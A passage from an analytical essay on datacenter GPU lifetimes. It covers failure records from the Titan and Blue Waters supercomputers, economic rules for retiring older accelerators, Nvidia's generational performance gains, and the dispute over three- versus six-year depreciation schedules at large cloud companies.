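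By July 2017 they had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, half of those in the machine. Nvidia no longer made the K20X and could not supply enough for a full replacement, so it used a model to predict which units would fail next. Age and heat were the main predictors. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and GPUs near the top failed sooner and more often.

Many of the 9,500 had probably never failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Only 4,220 of them had a recorded failure of either main type, a double-bit memory error or a lost connection to the server. Lost connections peaked at a GPU age of about 3.5 years, as did the first of two waves of memory errors.

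Statisticians treat the other 15,099 GPUs as "censored", meaning that each survived at least until its removal or the end of the records. This avoids counting the replacement of a healthy GPU as a failure. But it can overestimate survival when staff remove the units most likely to fail, as they did on Titan.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the original survival study, covers 4,220 failures over more than 100,000 GPU-years, which works out to about 4% a year. The rate for the original GPUs was somewhat higher, because some of those GPU-years belong to replacements that rarely failed. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the study's curves for the best-cooled third of the machine as showing that more than 95% of those GPUs survived three years and between 60% and over 90% survived six, depending on their position.

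Blue Waters, at the University of Illinois, had 4,228 K20X GPUs, most from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that operators replaced only 123 of them in more than eight years, or about 0.4% a year. A reboot fixed about two thirds of GPU faults. Heat may explain some of the difference from Titan's failure rate, but heavy use probably explains little of it. GPU use on Blue Waters fell sharply in 2020 while the failure rate stayed almost flat, so Bode and colleagues attributed the failures to age.

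Operators can easily mistake a fault for a dead part, as Blue Waters also shows. In the early years, staff replaced every ordinary processor that seemed to fail, but later tests showed that most of the removed processors still worked. Of 1,525 recorded processor faults, only 140 were real failures.

### The claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years

In late 2024 an investor who posts as Tech Fund quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company, on how long datacenter GPUs last. As Shilov reported the claim in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* (Tom's Hardware), GPUs at 60–70% utilization typically survive one to two years, and three at most. Shilov said that Tom's Hardware could not verify who the speaker was.

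Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid interview, probably arranged by Tegus, a company that pays insiders to answer investors' questions. Being paid gives a speaker a reason to sound certain. The architect was also less definite than the headline, speaking of constant heavy use "for a year or two" and adding, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." The "year or two" seems to describe the period of heavy use, but Shilov presents it as a typical lifespan.

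Shilov found the claim plausible because modern GPUs use 700 watts or more, but also calculated a much lower failure rate, about 9% a year, from Meta's Llama 3 data. Shilov counted 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from GPU memory over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The article gives the 148 as 30.1% of all 419 interruptions, but 30.1% of 419 is 126, which would lower the rate to about 8%. More importantly, the calculation counts every interruption as a permanent GPU failure. If only a third of these faults required a replacement, as on Blue Waters, the permanent loss would be about 3% a year.

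The next table shows the survival curves these rates imply, assuming for simplicity that each rate stays constant. The last column gives the resulting share of annual chip output that goes to replacements.

| Source of the rate | Loss per year | Working after 3 years | Working after 6 years | Replacement share at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Waters replacements | 0.4% | 99% | 98% | 0.3% |
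| Titan failures, average | 4% | 88% | 78% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3, every GPU or memory interruption counted as a death | 9% | 75% | 57% | 5.7% |
| Half of all GPUs dead within two years | 29% | 35% | 12.5% | 16% |

For GPUs to typically last two years, they would have to fail permanently more than three times as often as they interrupted jobs at Meta. No fleet with published replacement counts has come near that rate over its whole life. Titan came close during its worst period, but that period covered only part of the machine's life, and the failures had a specific manufacturing cause.

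Three years is more believable as a replacement schedule than as a physical lifetime. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centers typically use GPUs for around three years, in line with their warranties, and then sell the ones that still work. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and ran it for a year. The cluster had 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

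Cao and colleagues put the annual device failure rate at 6.25%, which is the number of failed parts of all kinds (eight) divided by the number of GPUs (128). The rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%, but only one GPU failed, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%. CPUs failed much more often, with five failures among 32.

### How long operators keep their accelerators

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) gives the clearest account of a long service life. It reports that GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, do intensive work for five to six years, during which they are busy 85–94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years. The account is first-hand, since Lavallée works at IDRIS, which operates the machine, and it contradicts the idea that constant use makes a GPU fail within three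 years. The paper's carbon calculation assumes a ten-year life, with six years of intensive use and four of lighter use, but this is partly a forecast because Jean Zay's H100s arrived only in 2024.

*On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, gives second-hand evidence from Microsoft's Azure cloud, quoting an analysis of when Azure retired its older GPU machines. Azure set retirement dates of August and September 2023 for machines with K80, P100 and P40 GPUs, which Nvidia had launched between 2014 and 2016, and September 2025 for machines with V100s. The analysis concludes that the first group served seven to nine years and the V100s about 7.5. But it counts from each chip's launch, and Azure could not have installed them all on launch day. A K80 that Azure installed two years after launch would have served seven years at most. The dates also don't show how many GPUs failed before retirement.

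According to Goedecke, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Goedecke also cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud division that the division had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, so by then the oldest of those servers were nearly six years old and others were much younger. A server can also stay in service after staff replace some of its GPUs.

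Such examples are open to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by its survivors. Google's old TPUs show that eight years of service is possible, but not what share of that generation lasted that long. The second-hand V100s were selected twice, because cards that had died in a data center were unlikely to reach the market, and Cao and colleagues then stress-tested the cards they bought and removed the weak ones. Blue Waters and Titan are better evidence because their operators tracked whole fleets from installation, including the GPUs that failed.

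### Why newer chips may age differently

The K20X is much older and smaller than the accelerators AI companies buy today. H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, according to a production study that *Leto* cites. Most of the increase may come from the H100s having more memory: 96 gigabytes each in that study, compared with 40 for the A100s. Per gigabyte, the H100 rate is only about a third higher.

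Higher power produces more heat, which was the best predictor of failure on Titan. Better cooling can offset the extra heat, and Jean Zay cools its H100s directly with liquid. Training large models also pushes hardware so hard that it can activate faults that a chip had from the start but that factory tests would miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

A chip shortage can shorten or lengthen chip lifetimes. Suppliers may rush new designs out, and buyers have a reason to accept chips with less testing. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) says that rapid development and rushed delivery probably contributed to the high error rates of A100s and H100s. Hasty installation doesn't always end badly, though. Blue Waters received its GPUs just as production began, and technicians installed them without the usual factory testing of complete nodes. A shortage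 also gives owners more reason to repair faulty chips, because they can't easily buy replacements.

Titan's record shows that failure data from a young fleet can be a poor guide to how long its chips will last. One failure a week among 18,688 GPUs is about 0.3% a year, and at that rate 98% of them would have lasted six years. Most of today's accelerators are less than three years old, so a fault that takes 3.5 years to peak would barely show in their data yet.

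Such a fault would remove less capacity than it might seem, provided chip output keeps growing fast. If output grows 2.5-fold a year and no other chips have retired, a defect that destroys all of one year's accelerators three years after they were made reduces the working stock by about 4%. If the defect also destroys the following year's accelerators, then two years old, the loss is about 13%.

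## When newer chips make an older one worth switching off

At the failure rates recorded on Blue Waters and Titan, most accelerators would still work after six years. Many retirements must therefore happen because owners switch off working machines that no longer earn enough. The rule for that decision depends on whether the owner has spare power, so the right choice for the same chip can differ between owners.

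### Running costs and money already spent

An owner with spare power and space should keep a working accelerator as long as

value of a year's output > costs that switching it off would avoid

The avoidable costs are mainly electricity, cooling and maintenance. Rent for floor space counts if the owner could give up the space, but not if the owner must pay anyway under a long lease. The purchase price doesn't count, because the owner has already spent it and can't recover it by switching off the chip. A second-hand dealer's offer does count, since the owner turns it down by keeping the chip. But if the buyer runs the chip, the sale doesn't change the number of chips running worldwide.

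These avoidable costs are small compared with the price of the hardware. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated them for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that costs about $3 million. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, of which $105,000 is electricity. That is 6% of the purchase price, or about 30 cents per GPU per hour. Cloud companies charged at least $6.6 million a year for such a rack in October 2025, so its earnings could fall by 97% and still cover these costs. (The estimate leaves out the cloud company's staff and software, so the true margin is narrower.)

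Newer chips can make an older chip's output less valuable, because customers can buy the same tokens from someone who produces them at lower cost. If anyone can buy new chips freely, competition pushes the price of tokens towards the full cost of producing them on a new chip, including the cost of buying the chip. The old chip is worth switching off once its running cost per token is higher than that full cost.

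### Why businesses scrapped working computers

Economists encountered the same problem with office computers. US businesses increased their real spending on computing equipment by 44% a year from 1992 to 1998, and they retired many older machines that still worked. In *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), Karl Whelan explained why they did this and showed that official statistics had undercounted the computers in use as a result.

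Whelan gives the example of a light bulb that shines at full power for exactly ten years. The bulb loses roughly 10% of its value each year because it has less time left, even though it gives the same light. A statistician who measures the stock of light by the bulbs' market value will therefore underestimate it. Whelan argued that US statisticians made this mistake with computers.

In Whelan's model, every computer needs support each year that costs a fixed fraction s of its original price. A $1,000 machine with s = 0.15 costs $150 a year to support. Its earnings fall at a rate q as better and cheaper machines arrive, and the owner retires it at the age T when its earnings only just cover the support. Per dollar of purchase price, it earns s at that moment, so at an earlier age a it earned s × exp(q(T − a)). Buyers pay a price equal to all future earnings minus support costs, discounted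 at a rate ρ that combines interest and physical wear. Working out that sum and rearranging gives

exp(qT) = (ρ + q) × (1/s + 1/ρ) − (q/ρ) × exp(−ρT)

The equation needs a computer to solve, but faster progress (a higher q) or dearer support (a higher s) always shortens the machine's life. For illustration, take s = 6.3% from the GB200 rack, assume an interest rate of 10% and ignore wear:

| Yearly fall in a chip's earnings | Age at retirement |
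|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 years |
| 33% | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years |
| 64% | 3.0 years |

On these assumptions, a chip has a three-year economic life only if its earnings fall by nearly two thirds every year. The model also assumes that buyers only just recover their money, but owners of GB200 racks were doing much better. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that, at the October 2025 prices, a fully used rack paid for itself in about a year. If a rack starts out earning $6.6 million and its earnings fall by 33% a year, they would take about nine years to reach its running cost, instead of six.

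Whelan tested the model against the prices of used computers. The model fit the prices of mainframes and terminals best with no physical wear and annual support costs of 17% and 15% of the purchase price, respectively. Wear was unlikely to explain the falling prices anyway, because most of the data came from IBM equipment sold with a contract under which IBM repaired or replaced worn parts. Prices also fell faster as the machines aged, as the model predicts for equipment close to retirement. Second-hand GPUs show the same pattern in Cao and colleagues' eBay data, although those prices begin only three or four years after each chip's release.

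With the corrected method, the US stock of computers in 1997 was larger than the official estimate by 24% for storage devices, 44% for personal computers and 72% for mainframes. But both estimates grew at nearly the same rate in the 1990s. Similarly, using market values for accelerators would distort an estimate of the working stock more than an estimate of its growth.

Lower support costs should help accelerators stay in use longer than office computers. In 1998, according to research that Whelan cites, firms spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every dollar of hardware. Support for a GB200 rack costs far less relative to its price, so newer chips have to improve more before the rack costs more to run than it earns.

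### The rule for a site with no spare power

Suppose instead that a data center already uses all the electricity its grid connection can supply. Installing a new chip then means removing an old one, and the owner has to ask what each kilowatt could earn. Replacing the old chip pays when

(new chip's earnings − running costs − yearly purchase cost) ÷ its kilowatts > (old chip's earnings − running costs) ÷ its kilowatts

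The yearly purchase cost is the new chip's price, with interest, spread over the years the owner expects to use it. It belongs on the left because the owner hasn't yet spent that money. The comparison still leaves out the old chip's purchase price, which the owner has already spent.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The new chip does six times the work of the old one and uses twice the power.

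| Per chip and year | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 kW | 2 kW |
| Earnings | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Running costs | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Purchase cost still to pay | none | $13,000 |
| Left over | $2,800 | $8,600 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $2,800 | $4,300 |

An owner with spare power buys the new chip and keeps the old one, since both make money. If the site has no spare power, the owner switches off the old chip even though it earns more than three times its running costs, because a new one would make $4,300 from the same kilowatt instead of $2,800. At a one-megawatt site, 500 new chips replace 1,000 old ones and do three times as much work.

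The power rule adds one avoidable cost to the first rule. Keeping the old chip means giving up the $4,300 that a new chip would make with the same kilowatt. With the $1,200 of running costs, the old chip would have to earn $5,500 to be worth keeping, and it earns less than that. When there is spare power, the kilowatt has no other use, so this cost is zero.

The answer is sensitive to prices, as these variations on the example show:

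| Situation | Old chip, per kW | New chip, per kW | Spare power | No spare power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,800 | $4,300 | keep | replace |
| New chips cost 40% more | $2,800 | $1,700 | keep | keep |
| AI output sells for half as much | $800 | −$1,700 | keep | keep |
| AI output sells for a quarter as much | −$200 | −$4,700 | switch off | switch off, buy nothing |

A fall in the price of AI output can therefore keep an old chip in use, because a new one would no longer earn back its purchase price. In this example, a fall of 19% is enough to prevent replacement, while the old chip itself becomes worthless only after a fall of 70%.

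### Nvidia's generations from Ampere to Feynman

How soon a chip is retired under either rule depends on how fast better ones arrive. Nvidia introduced the Ampere A100 in 2020 and the Hopper H100 in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported in 2025 that the Blackwell B200 had just reached full production and that an improved version, the B300, was due later that year. Each GB200 or GB300 rack links 72 of these GPUs so that they can work almost as one machine. Rubin followed in 2026, and Nvidia's roadmap has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

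That schedule may slip. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis found circuit-board problems had delayed the new rack meant to link more Rubin Ultra GPUs. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised large quantities of Rubin-based machines but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

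By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 (Hopper) performs 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an A100 (Ampere) and has a power limit of 700 watts instead of 400, so it does roughly 1.8 times as much per watt. Gains from later generations are harder to state as one number, because they depend on how fast each user receives tokens. A GPU that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. Old chips are fairly competitive when each user receives tokens slowly, but they fall far behind when tokens must arrive quickly.

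SemiAnalysis runs the main independent benchmark, InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) found that GB200 racks delivered up to 55 times the performance of H100s when each user received 75 tokens a second. Nvidia supplied hardware and its engineers helped tune the software, but the code is public. But the 55-fold gap is a best case, and a typical company offering the tested model, DeepSeek R1, delivered only about 35 tokens a second to each user.

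Much of this gain comes from the connections between GPUs. At 60 tokens a second per user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200, which is from the same generation but runs in a group of eight. At 130 tokens a second, the rack GPU had almost no advantage. An owner whose work fits on eight GPUs therefore has less reason to replace them with a rack.

The cloud company CoreWeave reported the first measurements of Rubin in July 2026. It found ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, at about 150 tokens a second per user. Nvidia also promised about a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out that the tenfold figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025. It found a much smaller lead over Blackwell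 racks with up-to-date software.

Nvidia claims far higher gains, citing InferenceX data that GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times Hopper's output per megawatt. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a further gain of up to 30 times for Rubin over GB300, on a newer model doing AI agent tasks. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

| Comparison | Source of the figure | Output per megawatt | Cost per token |
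|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 against Hopper | Nvidia, from InferenceX data | up to 50 times | up to 35 times lower |
| Rubin against GB200 with 2025 software | CoreWeave | 10 times at 150 tokens a second | about 8 times lower, according to Ibarra and colleagues |
| Rubin against Blackwell with July 2026 software | Ibarra and colleagues, using CoreWeave's Rubin data | about 2 times GB300 up to 100 tokens a second, 4 times near 200 | 1.5 times lower than GB200 up to 100 tokens a second, 3 times near 200 |
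| Rubin against GB300, running agents | Nvidia | up to 30 times | up to 35 times lower |

Only the Blackwell half of the July 2026 comparison is independent. The Rubin half relies on CoreWeave's test of a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results. The test also used short exchanges with an old model. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to do better on long agent tasks because it has more and faster memory. A factor of two to four is therefore probably too low for AI agents doing research, but "up to 30" is the most favourable point on a curve. Multiplying 50 by 30 does not give a reliable estimate of the gain over Hopper, because the two figures are best cases from different tasks.

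A chip's cost per token can also fall after it goes on sale if engineers keep improving its software. At 200 tokens a second, the GB200 cost five times as much per token as Rubin with 2025 software and three times as much with July 2026 software, so a year of programming had cut the GB200's cost per token by about 40%. Hopper has less room for improvement. Patel and colleagues saw no change in one H200 setup over four months, because its software was already close to the hardware's limit.

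These figures allow a rough test of both rules on a GB200. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running one GPU at $1.84 an hour for GB200 and $3.57 for Rubin. Running a GB200 costs about 30 cents an hour, or about a sixth of its full cost. Rubin's full cost per token is between a third and two-thirds of the GB200's, so under the first rule the GB200 stays on. It would be worth switching off only if chips with about a sixth of its full cost per token were available to anyone who wanted them.

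At a site with no spare power, it should already pay to replace a GB200, a GPU less than two years old, with a Rubin GPU, provided the site can house the new racks and Nvidia has some to sell. The cost figures imply that one Rubin does the work of 2.9 GB200s at speeds up to 100 tokens a second. If Rubin also does twice as much work per megawatt as the GB200, as it does against the GB300, then replacement pays when the GB200 earns more than about $2.15 an hour. The B200, a close relative of the GB200, rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026.

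The work of rewriting software can delay the switch to a newer chip. Programs tuned for Hopper don't run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Blackwell programs can run on Rubin, which makes that switch easier than the one from Hopper to Blackwell, but the switch to Feynman will require another large rewrite.

### Scarce chips and scarce power

A shortage of chips keeps old ones in use longer. It raises the price of new chips or makes buyers wait for them. In the worked example, replacement stops paying off once the purchase cost rises by 23%. Customers who can't get new chips also rent old ones, which raises the old chips' earnings. A company that receives only a few new chips will first install them wherever it has spare power, rather than replace machines that still make money.

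By contrast, a power shortage strengthens the case for switching off old chips at any site that can house new ones, because it makes each kilowatt more valuable. Across the whole market, though, the shortage keeps new chips waiting for data centers, which makes the old ones already running more valuable. Many older buildings lack the liquid cooling and heavy power supply that new racks need. Their power has no better use, so the first rule applies there even when power is short everywhere.

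Both shortages existed in 2026. In June, *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (Yu, 2026) reported that the industry's main worry had become whether electricity would arrive on time. By October, research firms were also naming construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles, according to *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026). In November, *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) described construction and permit delays that could defer hundreds of billions of dollars of spending.

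But chips were also in short supply. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributed the shortage to a lack of memory and of packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips had turned back to the H100, and that its rental price had risen 22% in a month.

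These accounts are compatible, since the two limits can affect different companies. A cloud company may have no powered building for the chips it has in storage, while a smaller firm has an empty hall and no chips to put in it. Demand has also not been strong everywhere. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an oversupply that built up over a few weeks. A lasting oversupply would at first weaken the case for replacing old chips, as in the worked example. Rental prices would have to fall much further before operators emptied their racks.

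The clearest decisions by operators in 2026 were to keep old chips. CoreWeave said it would rent out A100s until at least 2029. ServerNews' *CoreWeave продлила использование NVIDIA A100 до 2029 года* (2026) gives enormous demand for computing as the reason, while Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites power constraints and older infrastructure. The second explanation conflicts with the simple claim that scarce power shortens chip lives, but it makes sense for a site that can't easily take new racks. Tom's Hardware counts nine years from the A100's launch in 2020, but many of CoreWeave's A100s may be newer.

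Operators of the same chip can also differ on when to retire it. Microsoft's Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, but Google's cloud still offered GPUs of that generation, Volta, when the Nvidia vice president Ian Buck gave a talk transcribed by Andy730 in *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*. Buck cited this as evidence that Nvidia's products last. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim, but customers can check which GPUs a cloud company offers.

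Cao and colleagues, however, attribute the three-year replacement schedule of many data-center GPUs to the need to make room for new models, though they don't say how much of that need comes from limited power. Operators may also be able to fit more chips within their power limit without removing old ones. Data centers usually reserve enough electricity for every chip to run at its peak, which rarely happens, and Nvidia claims that software that manages this margin can fit up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. If that works in practice, operators will have to remove fewer old chips to make room for new ones.

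### Moving older chips to lighter work

Owners can move an older accelerator to other work instead of scrapping it. A large training run goes only as fast as its slowest GPUs, so operators want the newest and most uniform machines for it. A few older GPUs running a finished model can serve their own customers without slowing other machines. GPUs therefore usually move from training the largest models to running models, fine-tuning them (adjusting a finished model for a special purpose) or training small ones. 정 lists much the same jobs for the H100 today.

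In Whelan's model, firms also use old machines less and less before retiring them, because they move their workers to better ones. When cheap laser printers arrived, for example, offices kept their inkjets as backups. The later years of lighter work at Jean Zay follow the same pattern.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that this practice lets chips keep their economic value well after better ones appear, giving owners longer to recover their investment. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, argues more specifically in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that demand for open-weight models can keep older GPUs useful. Anyone can download these models and run them on rented GPUs, which Ornn calculates can cost as little as $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens produced if the GPUs are always busy. The cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of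 a comparable closed one. However, Ornn benefits from an active market for old GPUs, and real costs will be higher because few owners keep their GPUs busy all the time.

Lighter work, like any other work, extends a chip's life only if it earns more than the chip's running costs. At a full site, it must also earn more per kilowatt than a new chip would after covering its own purchase price. Work that earns slightly more than the running costs is therefore enough to keep an older chip on at a half-empty site, but may not be enough at a full one.

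There also has to be enough undemanding work for the older chips. As long as chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, accelerators more than three years old are a small part of total capacity, and owners should have little trouble finding such work for them. If sales grew only 1.3-fold a year, undemanding work would have to fill nearly half of all capacity.

Moving a chip from a training cluster to running AI researchers can even increase AI research labor. Planning can make such moves easier. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of the hardware-recovery company Re-Teck argues that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first install it.

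## The dispute over three-year and six-year useful lives

A company has to choose an accelerator's accounting useful life when it puts the machine into service, years before it can know when the machine will be worth switching off. The choice has become controversial because companies now spend so much on AI hardware. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, calculates that for $1 billion of GPU servers, the owner deducts $167 million from each year's profit with a six-year life and $333 million with a three-year life, although the purchase price is the same.

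### Useful lives at six companies

None of the big buyers reports a separate useful life for accelerators. They give one figure or range for all servers and networking equipment, including ordinary processors, storage and switches. The lives below come from their annual reports, as collected by Sean and, for Microsoft, in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. For Oracle, the table gives the range that *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports for the largest cloud and AI companies as a group.

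| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, or five for some equipment | January 2025: some equipment cut from six years to five |
| Microsoft | two to six years | July 2022: raised from four years to six |
| Alphabet | generally six years | January 2023: raised from four years to six |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | January 2025: most equipment raised to 5.5 years |
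| Oracle | five or six years | lengthened in recent years |
| CoreWeave | six years | January 2023: raised from five years to six |

Press reports sometimes get these figures wrong. *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李, June 2026) puts Meta's useful-life estimate at six years and implies that Amazon cut the life of all its data-center assets. Meta reports 5.5 years for most servers, and Amazon cut the life of only some of its equipment.

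Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was extending the useful life of its data-center buildings from 15 years to 25. The change did not apply to servers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the extension to operating history and expected use, according to CFO Dive. Sean's October 2026 review lists no change in server lives after January 2025 at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or CoreWeave. Some smaller companies were still lengthening theirs. Hudson Labs lists the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Fastly, which both went from five years to six.

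### Amazon's cut and Meta's extension

Amazon lengthened the useful lives of its servers three times before it shortened any, starting with a move from three years to four in 2020. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows that a move from four years to five in 2022, with a similar change for networking equipment, reduced that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion. A move to six years in 2024 reduced it by another $3.2 billion. In 2025, Amazon returned some of the equipment to five years because of the faster pace of technology development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". That change added $1.4 billion to the year's depreciation and reduced net income by $1.0 billion.

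The effect of the cut grew from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $510 million in the fourth, or about $2 billion a year. Depreciating new equipment over five years instead of six adds a thirtieth of its purchase price to each year's depreciation, and the increase is larger for older equipment. The fourth-quarter effect therefore suggests that at most about $60 billion of equipment is on five-year lives, roughly a third of the $172 billion of servers and networking equipment that Amazon (2026) reported at the end of the year.

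Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early. It recorded a charge of about $920 million for that year's last quarter and expected about $600 million more in 2025. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet says this proves that six years was too long. Cooper says the charge doesn't prove the earlier estimates wrong but does show that a change of plan eventually appears in reported results.

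The retirements were small relative to Amazon's fleet. If the equipment was halfway through its accounting life, the $1.5 billion in charges would mean it originally cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of the servers and networking equipment Amazon owned at the time. The charges also may not have involved accelerators, since the head of Amazon's cloud division has said the division had never retired an A100 server.

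Meta lengthened its useful lives on the same day that Amazon shortened some of its own. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the extension reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable because Amazon's estimate includes equipment bought during 2025, while Meta's covers only equipment in service before the year began.

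Under both US and international accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the time that a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can report different useful lives for the same machine. Amazon rents computing power to customers who may demand the newest chips, while Meta doesn't rent out computing power and can keep using an old chip to rank advertisements for as long as that is profitable. Critics cite the companies' different estimates as evidence that managers pick whatever life suits their profits, but the estimates could also reflect these different uses.

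### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, started the public argument in November 2025. He accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating depreciation by a total of about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028, and called the practice a common fraud. *The Useful Life Question* reports his estimate that the practice would inflate Oracle's 2028 profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

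The estimate depends on Burry's belief, reported in the National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), that a replacement cycle of two to three years, not the companies' four- to six-year schedules, reflects the hardware's real economic life.

If that assumption is right, $176 billion is probably too low, because spending has risen so fast. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, cites a Bloomberg estimate of $650 billion in AI capital spending for 2026, and 李 says that equipment accounts for about two thirds of an AI data center's cost. If companies put $430 billion of equipment into service evenly over 2026, a three-year life would produce about $180 billion more depreciation by the end of 2028 than a six-year life, from that year's purchases alone.

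The extra depreciation would bring costs forward without raising their total. If a company writes off a server in three years, it records no depreciation on that server in years four to six, so its profits in those years are higher than under a six-year schedule. Burry accuses companies of reporting costs too late.

Some of the support for a two- to three-year life comes from Nvidia's release schedule. *GPU Depreciation*, an unsigned wiki page, argues that new generations arrive about twice as fast as companies write off the old ones, so reported depreciation may be half what it should be. But a new generation doesn't by itself make the previous one worth switching off. In the model based on office computers, a chip was worth switching off after three years only if its earnings fell by nearly two thirds every year.

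Second-hand prices are better evidence, but they support Burry less than they may seem to. The National Law Review cites a report that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. If a company depreciates a system in equal yearly amounts, its book value after three years is half the purchase price on a six-year schedule and zero on a three-year schedule. A resale price of, say, 45% of the purchase price would be much closer to the six-year figure.

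### Brightman's argument from H100 profits

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, uses the profits of a single chip to argue for a useful life of about three years. By Brightman's figures, an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%. In its fourth year it lost more than $4,400, a return of minus 34%, and the losses then grew quickly. Tully reports that, in Brightman's view, the H100 becomes unprofitable because companies are short of electricity and newer chips do much more work per watt, not because it wears out.

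Some of these figures must be forecasts. Nvidia began delivering the H100 in late 2022, so no H100 had been in service for four years when Tully's article appeared in April 2026.

More importantly, Brightman counts an accelerator as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. But the purchase price has no bearing on whether to switch off a chip already bought. The two returns are consistent with a purchase cost of about $33,000, written off evenly over five years, if each year's profit is divided by the book value at the start of that year. If that guess is right, depreciation was about $6,600 a year, and the H100 that lost $4,400 in its fourth year still brought in about $2,200 more than it cost to run.

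By this calculation, a buyer who expected only four years of such earnings might have reason to regret buying late, but an owner with spare power would have no reason to switch the chip off. At a site with no spare power, though, three years could be a reasonable time to run a chip as well as to depreciate it, because of the energy scarcity Brightman describes.

Brightman also says that only about a third of the companies' spending adds capacity, and the rest is "maintenance" spending on replacements. That can't be true of working chips. AI capital spending was $250 billion in 2024. Even if the companies replaced in 2026 everything they had bought that year, at its original price, this would take only 38% of the $650 billion. Replacing just the lost computing capacity would cost much less, since new chips do more work per dollar.

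A calculation based on value comes much closer to Brightman's share. If spending in 2025 was about $400 billion, between the figures for the other two years, then writing off each of the three years' purchases over three years gives a charge of about $430 billion in 2026, or two thirds of that year's spending. This charge is a reasonable estimate of how much value the equipment loses, but not of how much is spent replacing retired machines.

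### The case for five or six years

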